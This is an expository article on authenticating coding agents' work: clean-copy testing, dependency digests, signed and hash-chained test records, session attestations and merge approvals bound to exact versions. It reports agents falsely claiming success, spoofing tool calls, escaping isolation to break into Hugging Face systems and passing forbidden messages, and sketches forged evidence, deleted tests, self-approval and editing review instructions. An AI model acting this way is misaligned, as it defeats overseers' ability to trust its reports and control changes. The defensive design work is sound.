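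Ten models each attempted the benchmark's 22 public repositories once. The checks found that the agent had broken existing behaviour in 24 of the 220 runs. The worst model did so in five of its 22 runs. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of these failures a test in the agent's own container would have missed, so the figures don't measure how much testing in the clean copy helps.

### Would the tests notice a fault?

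Running a weak test in a clean copy doesn't make it stronger. For comparison with the agents, Wu and colleagues wrote a template that adds the same standard files to any repository without reading it. In one project, the template's only test was `assert True`, which passes whatever the code does. The test passed in the clean copy, but a separate code checker reported 117 errors.

Mutation testing can expose such tests. Someone deliberately puts a fault into the code and sees whether the tests fail. Wu and colleagues did this for their 60 repositories, and the tests caught the fault in 24 and missed it in 27. Another three repositories had tests too weak to tell good code from bad, and six had no usable tests.

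The measured breakage rate for agents was 13% in repositories where the tests had caught the planted fault, 8% where they had missed it, and 0% where the tests were too weak to distinguish anything. The rates were probably lower because the weaker tests missed damage, not because the agents were more careful in those repositories. A developer who sees no failures after an agent's change should therefore check when those tests last caught a fault.

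A failed test isn't conclusive either. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of their automated builds. About 68% of those rerun builds were flaky, meaning the result could change even though the code hadn't. The share among all builds must be much lower, because developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect are flaky.

Jarmak therefore wants a verdict of "indeterminate" alongside accepted and rejected, for cases where nobody can show that the check ran properly on the right version. The remedy is to rerun the check on the same version and record every attempt, because someone who keeps rerunning a check and records only the pass will eventually accept some bad changes by luck. The benchmark similarly allows a retry when a container or a model service fails, but not when a valid patch gets a bad result, and it keeps the record of the original run.

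### When does a good result go stale?

Suppose the rounding fix passes all its checks on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague merges a change to the code that represents amounts of money. Monday's result still holds for Monday's code, but nobody has tested the two changes together.

Under Jarmak's rule, a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. This is safe but requires a lot of retesting. In a busy repository, correcting an email template would invalidate every test result for the invoices.

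Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that cancels fewer results. Assay ties each result to the code it covers and to everything that code depends on. It works with modules, which are normally directories. Suppose the billing repository has four: `invoices` uses `tax`, `tax` uses `money`, and `emails` uses none of the others. Assay computes a digest for each module from its own files and the digests of the modules it uses. If H is the function that produces a digest, then

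```
digest(money)    = H(files in money)
digest(tax)      = H(files in tax, digest(money))
digest(invoices) = H(files in invoices, digest(tax))
```

When the invoice tests pass, Assay stores the current value of `digest(invoices)` with the result. Tuesday's edit changes `digest(money)`, which changes `digest(tax)`, which changes `digest(invoices)`. The stored value no longer matches, so the result is stale. An edit to `emails` changes none of these digests, so the result remains valid.

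The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, which use a digest of the tested module alone or of the whole repository.

| Module edited after the invoice tests | Tested module only | Assay | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoices` | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| `money` | Still valid, wrongly | Stale | Stale |
| `emails` | Still valid | Still valid | Stale, needlessly |

Modules that depend on each other in a cycle share one digest, since a change to any of them can affect the rest. An edit changes the digests of only the edited modules and all modules that depend on them, so the changed digests also show how far the edit reaches.

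To see how much retesting this saves, Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to five public projects. After edits to four modules, Assay's rule required new results for 7.9% of FastAPI's 195 modules and 81.9% of Gin's seven. The whole-repository rule always required new results for every module. A rule that checked only the tested module missed 23% to 68% of the results that should have gone stale. Assay missed none, but Tiwari and colleagues appear to have assumed in this measure that Assay's own dependency map is correct.

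That map is the weak point because, for most languages, Assay finds dependencies by searching the text for import statements, so it can overlook code that a program loads while running. Upgrading an outside package could also change the rounding, presumably without changing the digest of `invoices`.

The digest for `invoices` doesn't include tests kept in a separate directory, because `invoices` doesn't use them, even though they use it. If a colleague adds a stricter invoice test, the old pass still counts as fresh. Assay would require a new result for the test directory before merging that colleague's change, which solves much of the problem.

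### What Assay checks before a merge

Assay can also block a merge until the change has enough evidence, which it determines without using a language model. It first identifies the modules the change affects. A minor change needs passing tests for the edited modules, and a wider one needs them for every affected module. Riskier changes also need a code-quality check, a scan for secrets and a stricter review, and the riskiest need a person's approval. A module counts as risky if it changes often or many others depend on it.

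Assay then blocks the merge if any required result is missing, stale or failed, has an invalid signature, or hasn't been accepted by someone other than its producer. The recorded command must look like a real test program and have produced output. The number of tests can't fall below the number in earlier evidence unless a person has approved the reduction.

Tiwari and colleagues tried this on a small Python project with 12 scripted scenarios. The three honest ones passed, including one with a dispute that a person had to settle. Assay blocked the other nine. In four of them, the evidence was missing, covered too few modules, predated the edit or was disputed by a reviewer. In two more, the scripted developer approved its own result or forged entries. In the last three, it broke the code, then recorded a failing test run, used a fake test command or deleted the test that would have failed.

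The deleted test is the most useful case, because the remaining tests did pass and the scripted reviewer had accepted the result. Assay still blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than before. Counting tests is a crude safeguard, though, and wouldn't show if an agent had changed the total that an invoice test expects, so someone still has to read the changes to the tests. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tracking individual tests as an improvement.

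No model was used in these experiments, and the same people wrote the checks and the misbehaviour they were tested against. The results show that the rules work as designed in 12 anticipated situations, but not whether Assay would catch a working agent's mistakes or whether agents produce better code with it. In the one trial on a real change, to a private application, the team found two defects in the rules about what evidence to require, which suggests that more use would turn up others.

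### Making evidence a condition of finishing

Ng and colleagues want the harness to apply such a condition earlier, when the agent says it has finished. They call this a runtime contract, meaning a set of requirements that the harness enforces while the agent works. For a code change, the harness would refuse to accept the task as complete until its log contained four events:

- a file write, recorded as a difference from the exact file that existed before the edit
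- a command that runs the developer's test suite, with a digest and the time
- the result of that command, including its exit code and output
- a commit that the log links to both the file write and the test result.

With this approach, the harness would have rejected the resumed agent's task because the log contained no file write, even if the agent had ticked every item on its list.

Ng and colleagues support this contract with surveys of existing systems and past incidents, but report no implementation or test of it. They judged from public documentation that 11 of 12 agent systems record tool output, but only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and a benchmark, hold back a submission until the evidence is there. They also examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model wrongly claimed success, and concluded that a test run was the missing evidence in seven. These surveys make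 a fair case that products collect evidence without using it, but they don't show how well the four events would work.

They also overstate what the contract can do when they argue that a patch designed to steal data couldn't produce a valid test run. Code can pass every test and still send data somewhere it shouldn't.

The four events also don't specify where the tests run, so an agent could satisfy the contract by running them in its own container, where the unlisted library and the old tax table are still in place. For the billing repository, the test command and its result should come from the clean copy instead.

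## How can a record of the agent's work be authenticated?

The commit gate may read a test result from a file that other programs could have edited since the tests ran in the clean copy. An auditor may read the result a year later. Both need a way to check that the record came from the process that ran the tests and that nothing has altered it since.

Agents sometimes produce false records. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security evaluation got past their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of the incident that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

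### Digests, shared keys and signatures

SHA-256 turns any input into a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of `hello world` begins with `b94d27b9`, and that of `Hello world` begins with `64ec88ca`. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so a developer who keeps the digest of `rounding.patch` can later tell whether the file has changed.

But anyone can compute a digest. If it sits next to the patch, whoever replaces the patch can replace the digest too.

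A message authentication code adds a secret key to the calculation. The usual kind is HMAC. For a key K, a message m and a digest function H,

```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K0 ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K0 ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here ‖ joins two strings of bytes, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. K0 is the key, padded with zeros to the block length of H, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. HMAC first hashes any key longer than that. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, repeated to the same length. HMAC hashes twice because, with SHA-256, the simpler H(K ‖ m) would let someone extend a message and compute a valid code for the longer message without knowing K.

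Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, because both require the same key. Suppose the checker, the process that runs the tests, shares a secret key K with the commit gate. The checker sends the gate a record m and the code HMAC(K, m). The gate checks the code by computing HMAC(K, m) itself and comparing the two. It could compute an equally valid code for a record it had made up.

This is harmless if one process writes the records and later checks them itself. It is less suitable for the billing repository, where the gate, the reviewers and an auditor all need to check the evidence, so each would hold a key that can also create it.

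A public-key signature scheme, such as the common Ed25519, uses two keys. The checker signs the record with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. The gate must use a public key whose owner is known, so it should take the key from a list that an administrator maintains and never from the record itself.

### Who can use the key?

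Neither method helps if the agent can use the key. As with the GitHub token, hiding the key from the agent isn't enough. If a signing service signs whatever the agent's account sends, the agent can get a valid signature on a report of tests that never ran.

*RAILS* (2026), a paper on commerce between agents, sorts evidence into six classes. The lowest is the agent's unsigned statement. A change signed with the agent's own key ranks just above it, because the signature ties the claim to the agent but involves no independent observer. Signatures from outside witnesses form a separate class, and the highest class is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct.

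The checker should write the record itself, from what it ran and observed, and should not sign records supplied by the agent. The signing key must also stay out of the test container, where the agent's code runs. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) points to a similar rule in SLSA, a security standard for software builds, which requires that user-defined build steps have no access to the signing key.

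### Chaining the records together

Signing each record separately doesn't show whether one is missing. Suppose the checker tested the rounding fix four times and the third run failed. Someone could delete the third record, and the other three would still have valid signatures.

A hash chain links each record to the ones before it. If r(i) is the i-th record, then

```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
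h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ r(i) )
```

The newest value, here h(4), is called the head. It depends on all four records and their order, so anyone who deletes or alters r(3) will get a different head when they recompute the chain. *PCM* (2026), a message protocol for agents, puts the same information in the records by giving each one its position in the run and the hash of the record before it.

Computing the chain requires no key, so someone who can rewrite the whole log can alter r(3) and recompute everything after it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires a signature on every record and a chain linking the records. If each signature also covers the previous chain value, nobody can rebuild the chain without the signing key.

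They can still cut records off the end, however, because r(1) to r(3) form a valid chain whether or not r(4) ever existed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which credits the method to Schneier and Kelsey (1998), notes that its theorem on chain integrity does not cover the last entry, "the row that matters most". In a test log, that entry often contains the final verdict.

The solution is to store the head separately from the log. After the checker writes r(4), it can send h(4) to the commit gate, which keeps it where nobody with access to the log can change it. The gate will then detect a log that stops at r(3). It needs the latest head because h(3) can verify only the first three records, so a missing fourth would go undetected.

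*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that combines a signature with a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. The timestamp is in a standard format and can show that the record existed by a certain time. The log's operator is supposed to extend it but never rewrite it. The recorder's verifier can also report that a record is intact but not trusted, which is useful because an undamaged signature from an unknown signer proves very little.

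A company may have to delete old records to protect privacy or save space. If it deletes r(1) and r(2) but keeps h(2), a reader can still check everything from r(3) onwards.

### An evidence record for the invoice fix

On Monday, the checker runs the invoice tests on the rounding fix. The record could look like this, with letters in place of long IDs and digests.

```json
{
  "repository": "example/billing",
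  "base_commit": "B",
  "patch_sha256": "P",
  "tests_sha256": "T",
  "command": "python -m pytest tests",
  "environment_sha256": "E",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "tests_passed": 214,
  "output_sha256": "O",
  "finished_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z",
  "previous": "h(3)",
  "signer": "billing-checker"
}
```

P is the digest of `rounding.patch`. The tests have their own digest because the developer's test for the missing cent isn't part of the agent's patch. E covers the container image and the installed package versions. The checker signs the exact bytes of the record. The gate identifies the signer by finding which trusted public key verifies the signature, because the `signer` field is only a label.

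Before a merge, the gate verifies the signature and checks that the patch's digest matches P. It also checks that applying the patch to B gives exactly the files to be merged. Finally, it compares the base commit, tests, command and environment with the project's requirements and checks the test result.

Suppose someone changes `return round(total, 2)` in the patch to `return round(total, 1)` after the tests, so the program rounds every invoice to the nearest ten cents. The record's signature is still valid because the record hasn't changed, but the digest of the patch is no longer P, so the gate rejects the patch.

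| What someone changes | Signature | Patch digest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of the patch | Valid | Doesn't match | Rejected |
| The same byte, and P in the record | Invalid | Matches | Rejected |
| `exit_code` from 1 to 0 after a failed run | Invalid | Matches | Rejected |
| Nothing, but uses the record for another base commit | Valid | Matches | Rejected for the wrong base |
| The same byte and P, then signs with the checker's key | Valid | Matches | Accepted |

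The last row is why it matters more where the key is kept than which signature scheme the project chooses.

The digests also don't detect changes to files they don't cover. *PCM* gives the example of a test settings file that Git ignores, which can change the result without changing the ID of the tested code. It proposes that a later draft of the protocol have the tests run in a clean copy.

The same proposal addresses the case where an agent makes an edit after the tests pass. The evidence would include every record made since the test run, including the latest, so the gate could check whether the agent had changed anything.

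### A standard statement and envelope

If every project invented its own record format, every gate would need its own program to read it. in-toto, a standard for evidence about how people and programs produce software, defines a common format called a statement. Written as a statement, the invoice record would look like this.

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
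    {"name": "rounding.patch", "digest": {"sha256": "P"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://billing.example/test-run/v1",
  "predicate": {"base_commit": "B", "exit_code": 0}
}
```

The subject is what the statement is about. The predicate holds the claims, shortened here to two of the record's fields. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, so a gate that requires a test run doesn't accept a licence check by mistake.

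The signature goes in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). JFrog's *Deploy Evidence Directly Using Your Own DSSE* describes its layout.

```json
{
  "payload": "<the statement, encoded as base64 text>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [
    {"keyid": "billing-checker", "sig": "<the signature>"}
  ]
}
```

The signature covers the payload type and the exact bytes of the statement. Signing the exact bytes avoids a common problem with JSON, where two files can hold the same data but have different digests because their spacing or field order differs. The signature doesn't cover `keyid`, which only helps the gate find the right key in its own list.

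### Tying the agent's sessions to a commit

The test record doesn't show which agent wrote the fix, what it read or which tools it called. Kainan and Hershman published a specification for recording these details in October 2026. Both work at JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would store the evidence.

Each agent session produces a log that records the harness, its version and a timeline of events. The timeline can include prompts, replies, the model's reasoning, and tool calls with their results. When someone commits the change, a program outside the agent's reach uploads the logs to a registry and signs an in-toto statement. The statement's subject is the commit, and its predicate identifies the harness, the person accountable, the result, and the address and SHA-256 digest of each log. The predicate can also list the models, tools, task and reviewers.

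A gate checks the record's signature against a list of authorised signers and compares the record's subject with a commit ID it obtained independently. It then recomputes the digest of every log. If the evidence is missing or a log doesn't match its recorded digest, the gate blocks the change. On GitHub, the check has to fail, because GitHub counts a skipped or neutral check as satisfied.

Kainan and Hershman give four versions of the evidence, each for a different use.

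| | Developer working with an agent | Unattended coding agent | Code review agent | Customer support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The commit | The commit | The commit | The session log |
| Owner | The developer | The identity the agent runs as | The review platform's operator | The support platform |
| Human reviewer | The same developer | None named | None named | Optional |
| Session logs | One or more | One or more | One | One, which may be left out |
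| Result in the example | Completed | Completed | Approved | Completed |

The two coding versions differ almost only in the reviewer, so a policy that requires one would block the unattended agent's commit. In the version with a developer, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, so the record can't show that anyone else reviewed the work. The record is better evidence than a Git author field, which whoever creates the commit can set to any name. However, its signature shows only that the recording program entered the developer's name.

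A second kind of record, called alignment evidence, covers rules written in ordinary language, such as a company's architecture guidelines. A separate program reads the session logs, decides whether the agent followed each rule and signs its verdicts. That program may be a language model, so a verdict can be wrong even if its signature is valid.

The specification is inconsistent about when the evidence should exist. Its coding examples end with a commit that is ready for review before a merge. A later note recommends naming the commit that reaches main, because developers often rewrite their local commits. Evidence for that commit would come too late for the billing repository, where the merge starts the deployment. The company could have the evidence signed for C before the merge and allow only fast-forward merges, which keep C's ID.

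The registry also needs protection from the agents. According to Kainan and Hershman, the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged forbidden messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's own registry product. The specification's examples store session logs in Artifactory. A registry is protected from an agent only if the agent has no credential that can write to it.

The specification describes these parts but doesn't report them in operation. JFrog's *Prompt to Release Traceability* likewise refers to "incoming" plugins that will store agent sessions as signed evidence.

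Two open-source tools already do something similar on the developer's computer. Patchwork can write an in-toto statement for each commit and save the signed envelope in the home directory and as a Git note, though version 0.6.9 leaves this off by default. agentdiff signs a record of the agent, the model and the lines it wrote, and stores it in the repository without a server. Both are easier to set up than a registry. But an agent with the developer's permissions can normally delete files in the home directory and the repository, and it may be able to use the signing key if the key is on the same computer.

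### Attribution and replay

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from January, records which lines of code came from an AI. For each range of lines, it can give the model, a link to the conversation and whether a human, an AI or both wrote them. If line 42 of `invoice.py` turns out to be wrong, the developer can follow the link to the conversation that produced it.

The format doesn't authenticate anything. Its schema has no field for a signature, and its examples identify pieces of code with murmur3, a fast hash function that isn't designed to resist forgery. It is also unfinished, since the sample records have the version number 0.1.0, which the schema's rule for version numbers doesn't allow. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams in April. A project that wants both attribution and authentication could put the attribution data inside a signed statement,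 and Kainan and Hershman suggest connecting the two formats in future. A draft schema by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) also combines file attribution with session records.

Another way to check the record is to replay the session. Repeating the logged edits from the base commit should produce exactly the files that were committed, and rerunning the logged commands in the same directory should produce the same output, byte for byte.

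Replaying a genuine log can easily fail to reproduce the final files or the recorded output. A formatter can change files without the harness logging an edit, and pytest prints how long the tests took, which varies from run to run. A forged log can reproduce the final files, because someone could write the fix by hand and then make up a log with a single edit that produces it. Replay is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a log than for proving who did the work. It should be run in a disposable environment without credentials, in case the log contains a deletion or a push.

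### Eighteen kinds of tampering

Hua, an independent researcher, runs a pipeline called System F, in which coding agents work on six projects, mostly in healthcare. A host separate from the agents' environment runs the checks and signs a receipt with Ed25519. The receipt covers the repository, the task, the base commit and digests of the code and the environment, and it expires within an hour.

In Hua's tests, the verifier accepted the original receipt. It rejected receipts with changed contents or a wrong key, expired receipts, and receipts for another task, base or environment. It also rejected code that had changed after signing.

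Hua credits an earlier system, described in *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), with closely anticipating these receipts. The paper argues that labels such as "reviewed", "tested" and "ready to merge" are only claims until current evidence supports them. The system lets work move to the next stage only when a program can verify fresh evidence tied to the current state of the tracked source files. "Proof" here means evidence that passes this check under stated assumptions about trust, and it doesn't mean that the code is correct.

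According to Hua, the system ties its evidence to digests of the source, the policy and the set of commands, and it rejected 18 classes of tampering in an offline test. Its trust model assumes a local signing key, a single host and an uncompromised runner. The test is therefore good evidence that the system detects changes made to a record without the key. The test doesn't cover an agent that has gained control of the runner and can sign a new record, as in the last row of the invoice table.

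System F reduces this risk by signing on another host, but its checks and publishing still share one virtual machine and one user account. Its scheduler also holds an administrator token. None of Hua's tests had an agent try to reach the verifier, and Hua has no figures on whether fewer bad changes get through with the receipts.

The two systems also differ in what they sign. *Proof-or-Stop* signs both the set of checks and the policy. The fields Hua lists for System F include neither, so an old receipt might still pass after the project makes its rules stricter. Hua raises this as an open question. The invoice record already includes the command and the tests, and it should include a digest of the policy too.

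The verifier can also be flawed. Hill (2026) reports in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* that a verifier he had written accepted forged evidence. A project that writes its own gate should keep altered records like those in the invoice table as permanent tests and confirm that the gate rejects each one for the expected reason.

### Valid signatures on false or incomplete records

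A valid signature shows that a known signer produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it doesn't show that the claims are true or that the record includes everything relevant.

Their own sample log illustrates the problem. An agent writes a file called `rate_limit.py` and reports that it has added a rate limiter, but the log's SHA-256 digest for the finished file is that of an empty file. This is surely a placeholder, since the examples don't come from a real deployment. But the gate's basic checks would accept the log, because they compare the digest of the whole log with the signed statement and don't compare the agent's report with the file.

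A checker that runs the wrong tests causes the same problem, because it can still put a valid signature on a pass. *Bounded Loops* adds that giving the checker a separate account and key doesn't make its errors independent of the agent's if the same model wrote both the fix and its test.

Completeness is harder still to guarantee, because a recorder can sign only what reaches it. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if the recorder has an error, so that recording never interrupts the work. This is reasonable for a tool that helps developers investigate problems, but a sealed record can have gaps as a result. A companion paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), limits the guarantee to what the recorder observed and says that users must still trust the recording process and the signer.

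A gate can partly compensate by treating a missing test record as a failure, but it can't require a record of a session when nothing indicates that the session took place. If the developer asks a browser chatbot for the rounding fix and pastes the answer into `invoice.py`, the coding agent's logs can all be genuine and correctly signed without containing the conversation that produced the code.

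## What must a human approval be tied to?

A signed test record identifies the exact version that passed, and the reviewer's decision should be recorded just as precisely. Suppose the company's log has the entry "Alice approved" next to the rounding fix. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such an entry doesn't show what she approved, which rules applied or which steps the work had gone through. Nobody can tell from it whether Alice saw the test results, or whether the agent edited `invoice.py` after she read it.

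The entry may not refer to a merge. On GitHub, Alice could have approved the change itself or only allowed automated workflows to run on the agent's branch. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) therefore requires an approval record to include the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version with its hash, and the time. Approval of one risk doesn't count as approval of another unless an explicit policy allows it.

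### Approving a command

A permission prompt ties the user's decision to one command, usually to its text. *CAVA* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking agents' actions, argues that text is a poor basis for approval because different texts can have the same effect. For example, `rm notes.md` and `rm ./notes.md` delete the same file. The protocol works out the command's effect and ties the approval to that effect.

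Prompts can still prevent damage during the work, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that prompts leave no approval record that a later merge could depend on.

GitHub added another kind of approval in July 2026, for agents that label, assign and close issues. An agent can suggest a change that takes effect only if a person accepts it. GitHub (2026) calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

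### What a GitHub review covers

A required review on a protected branch is stronger, because GitHub's server blocks the merge without it. The project's settings, described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, determine what happens when someone pushes a new commit after the approval.

| Setting | Effect of a new commit after approval |
|---|---|
| Required reviews only | The approval still counts |
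| Dismiss stale approvals | GitHub cancels the approval if the diff has changed |
| Require approval of the latest push | Old approvals still count, but someone other than the person who pushed must approve the latest version |

OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends dismissing stale approvals, because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub presents the last setting as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, but agrees that dismissal protects better against unapproved additions. Dismissal suits the billing repository better, because an agent may still be pushing commits when Alice clicks "Approve".

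Even with dismissal, the approval covers a diff and not the whole program. If a colleague merges a change to the code that handles money, the diff for `invoice.py` stays the same and Alice's approval can stand. GitHub's strict status checks require the branch to be up to date with main, so the tests run on both changes together, but Alice may still never have looked at the combination.

Before GitHub changed its rules, it could add up approvals from separate pull requests if their branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target (GitHub, 2023). It also accepted merge commits that users had made by hand, even if these contained unreviewed changes.

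The current defaults also let administrators bypass the rules and let anyone with write access report a status check as passed. A project can turn off the administrator bypass and name the only app whose report counts. If the agent's account has write access, the billing company should do both and restrict who can dismiss reviews.

With those settings, an agent that holds a merge token still can't merge an unapproved change, which partly addresses the worry that the power to merge has become separate from approval. The settings don't help if the agent can act through Alice's own account, because GitHub would record the agent's approval under her name.

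### Extra rules for Copilot's pull requests

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. When a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to write a change, Copilot is formally the author, so this rule alone wouldn't stop the developer from serving as the independent reviewer. But according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, so someone else has to approve the change.

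This is a sensible rule, though a company with only one developer can't satisfy it. GitHub describes the rule specifically for Copilot. If another company's agent opens pull requests through its own bot account, the developer who gave it the task may well count as a second person.

Workflows also wait for human approval when Copilot pushes changes, because the workflows may have access to passwords and tokens. GitHub advises reviewers to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully before approving. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive this approval, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. Test results then arrive sooner, but the agent's code runs before anyone has read it.

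### How a guarded commit works

Branch protection ties an approval to a diff. Bindschaedler and colleagues also want to tie it to the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the rules and the steps the work went through. Their design depends on four trusted parts.

- The transaction manager opens a transaction for each risky action, here the merge, and fixes the version of the rules that will apply.
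- The plan validator checks that every route to the merge includes the required approval.
- The ledger service stores decisions in an append-only ledger.
- The adapter alone holds the merge token and carries out the merge.

The agent and the software that schedules its work are untrusted. Someone who controls them can prevent a merge but can't forge an approval or merge without one, provided the token is out of their reach. The researchers suggest several ways to ensure this, such as a short-lived token that works only for one transaction and one version of the change. The protection fails if an attacker takes over any of the four trusted parts.

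For the rounding fix, the transaction manager first records the current rules and the ledger's last entry. The plan is to collect the change, run the checks, ask a person and merge. The system then puts the diff, the test results and any other required evidence into a fixed bundle and shows it to Alice. She can approve, edit or reject the change. Her approval record could look like this.

```json
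{
  "transaction": "billing-318",
  "decision": "approve",
  "decision_type": "merge_to_main",
  "reviewer": "alice",
  "reviewer_role": "billing_reviewer",
  "base_commit": "B",
  "candidate_commit": "C",
  "evidence_sha256": "V",
  "policy_version": 7,
  "ledger_start": 1204,
  "decided_at": "2026-10-05T15:05:00Z"
}
```

V is the digest of the bundle. The ledger keeps the bundle and the version of the program that displayed it, so an auditor can reconstruct what Alice saw on that screen. The ledger won't include anything important that a colleague told her in a chat.

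The merge can also fail halfway. If GitHub doesn't respond after the ledger has stored the approval, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the record, so the receiving service can detect the repeat. The identifier matters more for an action such as sending an invoice than for a Git merge, which does nothing the second time.

### The four conditions

The adapter merges only if all four of these hold.

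1. **The work went through the right approval.** A change to `invoice.py` might need a billing reviewer, while a change that also touches deployment settings might need an operations engineer. The adapter checks the steps that actually took place, and an approval from a different route doesn't count. The language model never supplies the list of steps.
2. **The decision used the current transaction's rules.** The record must have the same policy version and the same starting point in the ledger that the transaction manager fixed at the beginning.
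3. **The adapter is about to merge exactly what the reviewer approved.** If Alice edited the change herself, the record holds digests of the version before her edit, the edit and the result, and the adapter may merge only the result.
4. **Any substitute for a new human decision is valid.** If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, that approval or rule has to pass its own tests.

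If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge. A problem with the steps goes back to the plan validator, and a missing or invalid approval usually requires asking a person again.

Compared with the simpler arrangements, the design preserves more of the decision.

| | What the person approves | Evidence they saw | Version of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command prompt | One command | Not tied to the merge | Not tied to the merge |
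| GitHub review with stale approvals dismissed | A diff | Not frozen | Not tied to the approval |
| Guarded commit | An exact version | Stored and tied by digest | Tied to the approval |

### Three attempts to merge the invoice fix

In the simplest case, Alice approves C on Monday and nobody changes anything. The adapter finds her record in the ledger. The work went through a billing review, both the record and the transaction have policy version 7, and the commit waiting to be merged is C. No reuse or automatic rule is involved, so the fourth condition needs no further check, and the adapter merges C.

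Suppose that after Alice approves C, the agent edits a comment in `invoice.py` and commits the result as D. Her record still names C, so the third condition fails and the adapter refuses to merge D, just as it would if the agent had changed the rounding rule. This may be annoying when only a comment has changed, but someone would have to read D to know that.

An approval can also fail when the code hasn't changed. Suppose Alice approves C on Monday, but the company cancels the merge because of a release freeze. On Tuesday, it adopts policy version 8, which requires someone from finance to approve changes to invoices. The merge now needs a new transaction, which uses version 8. Alice's record has version 7, so the second condition fails and the adapter blocks C, even though every test still passes.

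This protection works only if the company starts a new transaction. As the design is described, a transaction keeps the policy version it began with, so one opened before the rules changed could presumably still merge under the old rules. A company that tightens its rules after an incident should therefore cancel the transactions already open.

If the approval record named only the patch, the adapter could apply it to a newer main that Alice had never seen. Naming C and allowing only fast-forward merges prevents this.

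### When can an earlier approval count again?

Agents sometimes propose the same change twice, and reviewing identical material again may waste effort. Commey's broker makes every approval single-use, and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) ties each piece of evidence to one request and gives it an expiry time. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow reuse of an earlier decision if it passes three tests.

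- The policy version is the same.
- The material is the same after the system removes differences that don't matter, such as the order of the files or the style of line endings.
- The earlier reviewer's credentials meet the current requirement, and a fresh check shows that they are still valid.

Each reuse creates a new record that points to the original decision. A reused decision can't serve as the source for another reuse, so the ledger never builds up a chain of copies. If any test fails, a person has to review the change.

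For code, "the same material" means the same repository, policy version, normalised diff and check results, but not necessarily the same base commit. If a colleague changed the money-handling code and the rounding patch was proposed again, the old approval could still match unless one of the checks produced different output. The researchers say that reuse is safe only if the comparison includes everything relevant to the decision, or a check covers whatever it leaves out. The billing repository's comparison should therefore include the base commit, even though approvals would then be reused less often.

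### When can a rule replace the reviewer?

The design also lets a company set a rule for skipping human review of some kinds of change. The rule has to define which changes it covers, which checks they must pass, which faults those checks would miss, and how to undo a bad result. In the example, a rule merges documentation automatically if every changed file is on a fixed list and the checks pass. Changes to login code, cryptography, dependencies or deployment scripts still need human review.

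Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that a rule can be too broad for its checks. They also warn that the system may treat different changes as the same and reuse an approval where it doesn't belong, or that the plan may omit a route the work can take, so the approval step only appears to cover everything. The ledger records which rule or match led to each merge, which helps someone find the cause of a mistake afterwards.

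Even "documentation only" is hard to define. GitHub says that Copilot's code reviewer reads instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, so a rule that allows changes to any Markdown file without human review would let an agent change the instructions for later reviews.

Products now offer automatic approval, too. Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's approval count as a required approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel the approval. GitHub's general page on required reviews still states that Copilot's reviews don't count, but that statement seems to predate the feature.

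Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, not from main. This makes new instructions easy to test, but it also lets a change alter the instructions for its own review. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a safer arrangement in which the policy file comes from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

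Claude Approvals launched in beta in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can reach main without any person touching it, given the right policy and with GitHub's automatic merging turned on. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode.

There is still little evidence that removing people from code review is safe. Anthropic says that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures, and Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) notes that automated review was part of a broader process there, so they don't isolate the effect of removing people.

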